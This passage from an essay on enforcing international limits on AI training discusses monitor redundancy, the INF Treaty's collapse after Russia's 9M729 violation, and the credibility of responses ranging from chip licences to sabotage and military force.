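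More monitors also produce more false alarms. If each of the original three raises a false alarm 2 percent of the time, at least one will do so about 6 percent of the time. The parties could choose to act only when at least two of the three raise an alarm. If the monitors were fully independent, that would cut false alarms to about 0.1 percent but increase the share of violations missed from 0.1 to 2.8 percent. Following up every alarm with a more careful test instead would avoid much of that increase.

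Redundancy therefore works well against a broken sensor, a careless inspector or an occasional misjudgment by software. It does little when the monitors share a flaw, however many the parties buy. The table gives examples of shared flaws and of evidence that might remain reliable despite them.

| Shared flaw | What it could defeat | Evidence that might survive |
|---|---|---|
| A weakness in one chip design | Attestations from every chip of that type | Power readings and physical inspection |
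| Recordings of permitted work that the operator corrupted | Every sensor that uses them as a reference | Re-running declared jobs |
| A blind spot in one AI model | Every monitor built on that model | Human review, or a model from another developer |
| A company's control over access | Every evaluator who needs its permission | Whistleblowers, or inspectors with a legal right to enter |

Shared flaws are also hard to notice, because monitors that are all wrong in the same way will agree with one another. The parties can't tell from ordinary records whether the 5 percent in the example should be 1 percent or 20. They can learn more by secretly planting harmless violations and seeing which monitors catch them. These tests should include disguised violations like the one Kimpson's corrupt recordings hid. People who didn't build the monitors should design the tests, because the builders may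 miss the same things in the tests that they missed in the monitors.

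## What follows when a violation is found

Even a flawless monitor only supplies information. The other parties still have to act on it, and a cheat may expect that they won't. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, raised this problem in a January 1961 article that asked, "After detection—what?" Governments were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, and the debate was mostly about how to detect secret ones. Iklé argued that detection would not deter a country that thought it could "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction", as Roberts (2001) quotes in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*

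A violator has some reason to hope it will escape punishment. Other governments may doubt the evidence, argue about it for months, or excuse the breach because they want to keep trading with the violator. Iklé expected sanctions to affect cautious violators more than adventurous ones, and he thought world opinion was weak because people soon forget. Roberts adds that countries take little interest in a violation that doesn't threaten them. Middle Eastern states, for example, did little about North Korea's nuclear programme.

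Suppose monitoring detects every violation, and a party that cheats gains 1 if nobody responds and loses 4 if somebody does. If the other parties respond to only 15 percent of violations, cheating still gains 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 4, or 0.25, on average.

Iklé's *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) separates responses that restore the situation that would have existed without a treaty from responses that go further. Iklé thought that the first kind would deter little, because the cheat could reason, "heads you lose, tails we're even". He wanted the injured country to show that it would spend more on arms than before and accept the risk of sharper competition. His objection is strongest against a party that never valued the treaty, since one that prefers the treaty to an arms race loses something when the race resumes.

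### The end of the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty banned a whole class of missiles, which made violations relatively easy to recognise. Russia nevertheless probably began secretly developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, by the mid-2000s, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*. The treaty allowed missiles meant for ships or aircraft to be tested from a fixed launcher at ranges over 500 kilometres. Russia tested the 9M729 well beyond that range from a fixed launcher, then at shorter ranges from a mobile one. Each test could pass as lawful, but by combining them Russia developed a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

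American intelligence noticed suspicious activity as early as 2008, according to press reports cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. The United States raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and made its first public accusation in July 2014, without describing the missile or the evidence. Russia denied the accusation, demanded to know how the Americans had detected the violation, and accused them of violations of their own. A full answer could have exposed American intelligence methods.

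The United States later gave Russia the coordinates of the tests and the names of the companies involved. It published the missile's name only in late 2017. Russia then admitted that the missile existed but said its longest flight had covered less than 480 kilometres. Coats publicly explained the two kinds of test in November 2018, more than four years after the first public accusation.

Russia apparently deployed the missile in December 2016, while the dispute was still unresolved, and an American official confirmed a deployment the following March, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. The treaty's dispute commission met in November 2016 and December 2017 without settling anything. In December 2017 the Trump administration announced economic measures against companies that worked on the missile and began research, within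 the treaty's limits, on an American equivalent.

In January 2019 Russian diplomats offered to display the 9M729 missile if the United States would show that its launchers in Romania couldn't fire banned missiles. The Americans insisted that Russia destroy the 9M729, and gave notice of withdrawal on 2 February. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019, five years after the public accusation and about eleven after the first suspicions. Russia's violation was one reason for the withdrawal. Another was President Trump's complaint that the treaty put the United States at a disadvantage to China, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty* (2019).

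American intelligence seems to have caught the violation, but the United States had no remedy that Russia feared. Withdrawal was the restorative response Iklé had warned about, and it released Russia from a treaty that Coats thought it probably wanted to escape. In October 2025 a Ukrainian official said Russia had fired the 9M729 at Ukraine 23 times since August, according to Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025). One reportedly flew 1,200 kilometres, two and a half times the range Russia had admitted to. Russia has also dropped its moratorium on deploying such missiles, and Russia and the United States are both developing more of them, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*.

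The treaty had still done a lot of good, since the two sides destroyed more than 2,600 missiles under it. The United States could also be patient. Its defence secretary, James Mattis, said in 2017 that the violation gave Russia no "significant military advantage". But governments could not safely spend five years arguing about a secret AI project.

### Companies and their governments

A company that breaks a limit on training is easier to deal with than a state, because its own government has courts and police. A judge can hear secret evidence in private and, within days, order the company to stop. Officials can then seize the chips or cut off the electricity. If they turn out to be wrong, the government can compensate the company for the lost time.

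Punishment is slower, as a trial may take years, and a company that expected a decisive lead might pay almost any fine. Criminal liability could deter its executives and engineers personally. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires each country to punish forbidden AI research severely enough to deter it. It cites the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a possible template for severe penalties. Under that act, someone who leaked nuclear secrets with treasonous intent could face execution.

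None of this works if the government secretly supports the company. A treaty could therefore give the government a short deadline, perhaps two weeks, to stop the company. If the government missed the deadline, the other parties would treat the violation as the government's own.

States have no court or police force above them to enforce treaties. The UN Security Council can impose sanctions for violations of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the United States, China and Russia can each veto them. In 2001 Roberts found few cases in which anyone had brought a serious violator back into compliance without a change of regime.

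### Choosing a response

The table gives rough judgments about the main responses to a breach of a limit on AI training.

| Response | Speed | Credibility | Cost of acting on a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| More inspection | Days, if the treaty already grants access | High, because it costs the accuser little | Low: some disruption and exposed secrets |
| Public exposure | Days to publish, perhaps years to persuade | Moderate, because the best evidence may be secret | Moderate: people trust the next accusation less |
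| Loss of chip supply | Months before shortages matter | Moderate, and lower if the violator makes its own chips | Moderate: lost trade and a push towards self-sufficiency |
| Fines or prosecution of companies | Days for a court order, years for a trial | High only if the company's government wants to act | Usually low, because compensation is possible |
| Resuming training | Weeks or months | Depends on how dangerous the other side thinks a race is | High: the agreement may collapse |
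| Sabotage | Hours if prepared, otherwise months | Moderate, because it is deniable but may fail | High: an innocent country may retaliate |
| Military force | Days or weeks | Low against a nuclear power | Extreme: possibly a war |

Cutting off new chips doesn't affect the ones the violator already has. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests that chips could need a licence to operate, and that the authorities could revoke it. It suggests that chips could also deactivate themselves when they exceeded a limit. This would be much faster than a trade embargo, and reversible after a mistake. But the chips would need the feature built in, and governments might fear that a rival would switch off their data centres on a pretext.

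The other side could also resume training. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that a country can abandon an agreement as soon as it detects a defection, but one that secretly prepared to cheat may have a head start. The threat to resume also has to be believable.

Gan works out when restarting development would be worthwhile. In the main example, each country assigns a value of 4 to strategic control and 1 to everything else it would keep by surviving. If its rival cheats, restarting wins back half the control but raises the chance of catastrophe from 20 to 40 percent. With a 60 percent chance of survival, the regained control is worth 0.6 × 2, or 1.2. The losses are 0.6 from the extra development and 0.2 from the added risk to everything else, for a total of 0.8, so restarting is worthwhile.

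But if a race carried an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, the regained control would be worth only 0.4 and the losses would rise to 1.2. The honest country would then do better to stay paused and let the cheat win, so a government's threat to resume building AI may become less believable as its fear of AI grows. Gan finds the same problem in one scenario at the higher levels of risk, where the threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous.

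False alarms are a reason to begin with milder responses. If acting on a false alarm does harm *C*, and acting on a real violation prevents harm *H*, a government should act when the probability of a real violation exceeds *C*/(*C* + *H*). If inspecting an innocent country does harm of 1 and *H* is 100, the threshold is about 1 percent, so even weak evidence justifies an inspection. If an airstrike on an innocent country does harm of 100, the threshold for a strike is 50 percent. A signal that left a 32 percent chance of cheating would therefore justify an inspection but not an airstrike.

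### Sabotage and force

Some strategists expect states to attack each other's AI projects with or without a treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence. A state that feared a rival's superintelligence would disable the project before it succeeded, and the prospect of such attacks would discourage states from trying to build one. Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes escalating attacks, from cyberattacks to the destruction of data centres. The standoff would be stable only if each side could see what the other was doing and sabotage it.

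The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would make such attacks lawful among its members. Its first responses to a violation are extra monitoring, the surrender of chips and sanctions. As a last resort, a member with credible evidence that anyone was trying to build superintelligence could take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks, chip seizures and the bombing of data centres. The member would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and why, and stop once the threat had ended. Other members would promise not to retaliate, and the treaty's Executive Council would review the attack afterwards.

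Yudkowsky and Soares also want force available as a last resort. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* they write that saving humanity would justify even a war if the violator escalated. They want the threat to be as clear as possible so that nobody has to carry it out. They cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent, and the draft treaty adds the bombing of Iraq in 1998. But neither country had nuclear weapons. If the United States bombed a data centre in China, which has them, a promise not to retaliate would probably count for little.

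The obvious objection to threats of force is that they could start the war they are meant to prevent. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that deterrence by sabotage raises the risk of nuclear escalation, partly because it works only if a project's leaders believe that a rival would attack. But they also argue that an unrestrained race raises the same risk, and they don't decide which is more dangerous. They expect deterrence to be temporary in any case, because better chips and algorithms will make forbidden projects easier.

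The more a government values preventing superintelligence, the more likely it is to strike by mistake. A government that valued prevention at 10,000 rather than 100, and the harm from a mistaken strike at 100, would find a strike worthwhile at a 1 percent chance of a violation. Its threat would be very credible, but it might bomb a country over a faulty sensor. A quick inspection before any use of force is therefore important, except perhaps when a forbidden training run is about to finish.

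### Deciding in advance what is serious

Governments will find it easier to excuse a breach if they haven't agreed beforehand which breaches matter. During the Cold War, American officials learned to distinguish Soviet cheating that changed the military balance from cheating that merely showed bad faith. An AI agreement could similarly distinguish, for example, a late inventory from a hidden site with 10,000 chips.

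The draft treaty presumes that any unauthorised AI development beyond its limits aims at superintelligence, so the accuser doesn't have to prove what a project was for. This presumption is sensible for a large secret training run but harsh on a university that miscounts its computing operations. A real treaty would need a separate category for small, honest errors.

Treating a refusal to admit inspectors as a serious breach in itself would also help. Everyone can see a refusal, whereas evidence about the computations inside a site may come from a spy whom nobody wants to expose. The first response could be automatic and reversible, such as switching off the chips at declared sites. Stronger measures should still require a decision, because a government may obstruct inspectors for reasons other than hiding a violation, as Iraq did.

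The draft gives a country 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint, five days to explain itself, and 24 hours to open a suspected site once an inspection is called. But calling an inspection requires consensus in the Executive Council, which would seem to let the United States or China block an inspection of its own territory. The accuser would then have to accept the refusal or act alone, which could turn a dispute about chips into a military crisis.

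### The time available

Other countries can stop a violator from taking the lead only if they detect the breach, choose a response and carry it out before the violator catches up. Gan estimates that a country six months behind the leader when both pause would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position if it cheated from the start. Because computing power grows during the pause, the country would need only 8.6 months if it began cheating after one year, and 5.7 months if it began after two.

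If monitors took six months to notice a violation and governments took another two to respond, the eight-month delay would be short enough at the start, barely short enough a year later, and more than two months too long after two years. A cheat with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months, even at the start. In Gan's main example, each extra month that governments take to restart shortens cooperation by about four months.

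These figures assume that overtaking a paused rival is decisive. It may not be, since in Gan's simulation the original leader can still restart and reach the most advanced stage first. But the assumption could also be too favourable to the honest side. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months and notes that one developer has built a large data centre in around four. A cheat with 100,000 H100s already hidden wouldn't need to build one and could finish a forbidden training run within a month, perhaps before the other governments had agreed on how to interpret the evidence.

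Governments could also slow the violator down. Protecting the leader's algorithms better would help, because in Gan's simulation halving the rate at which knowledge reaches the follower adds about three months to its catch-up time. Dismantling existing chips and the factories that make them would slow the violator much more. Scher and colleagues think it might then take a decade or more to build what it needed. Their treaty leaves the chips in place so that people can keep using today's AI, and it therefore depends on governments being ready to act within weeks.
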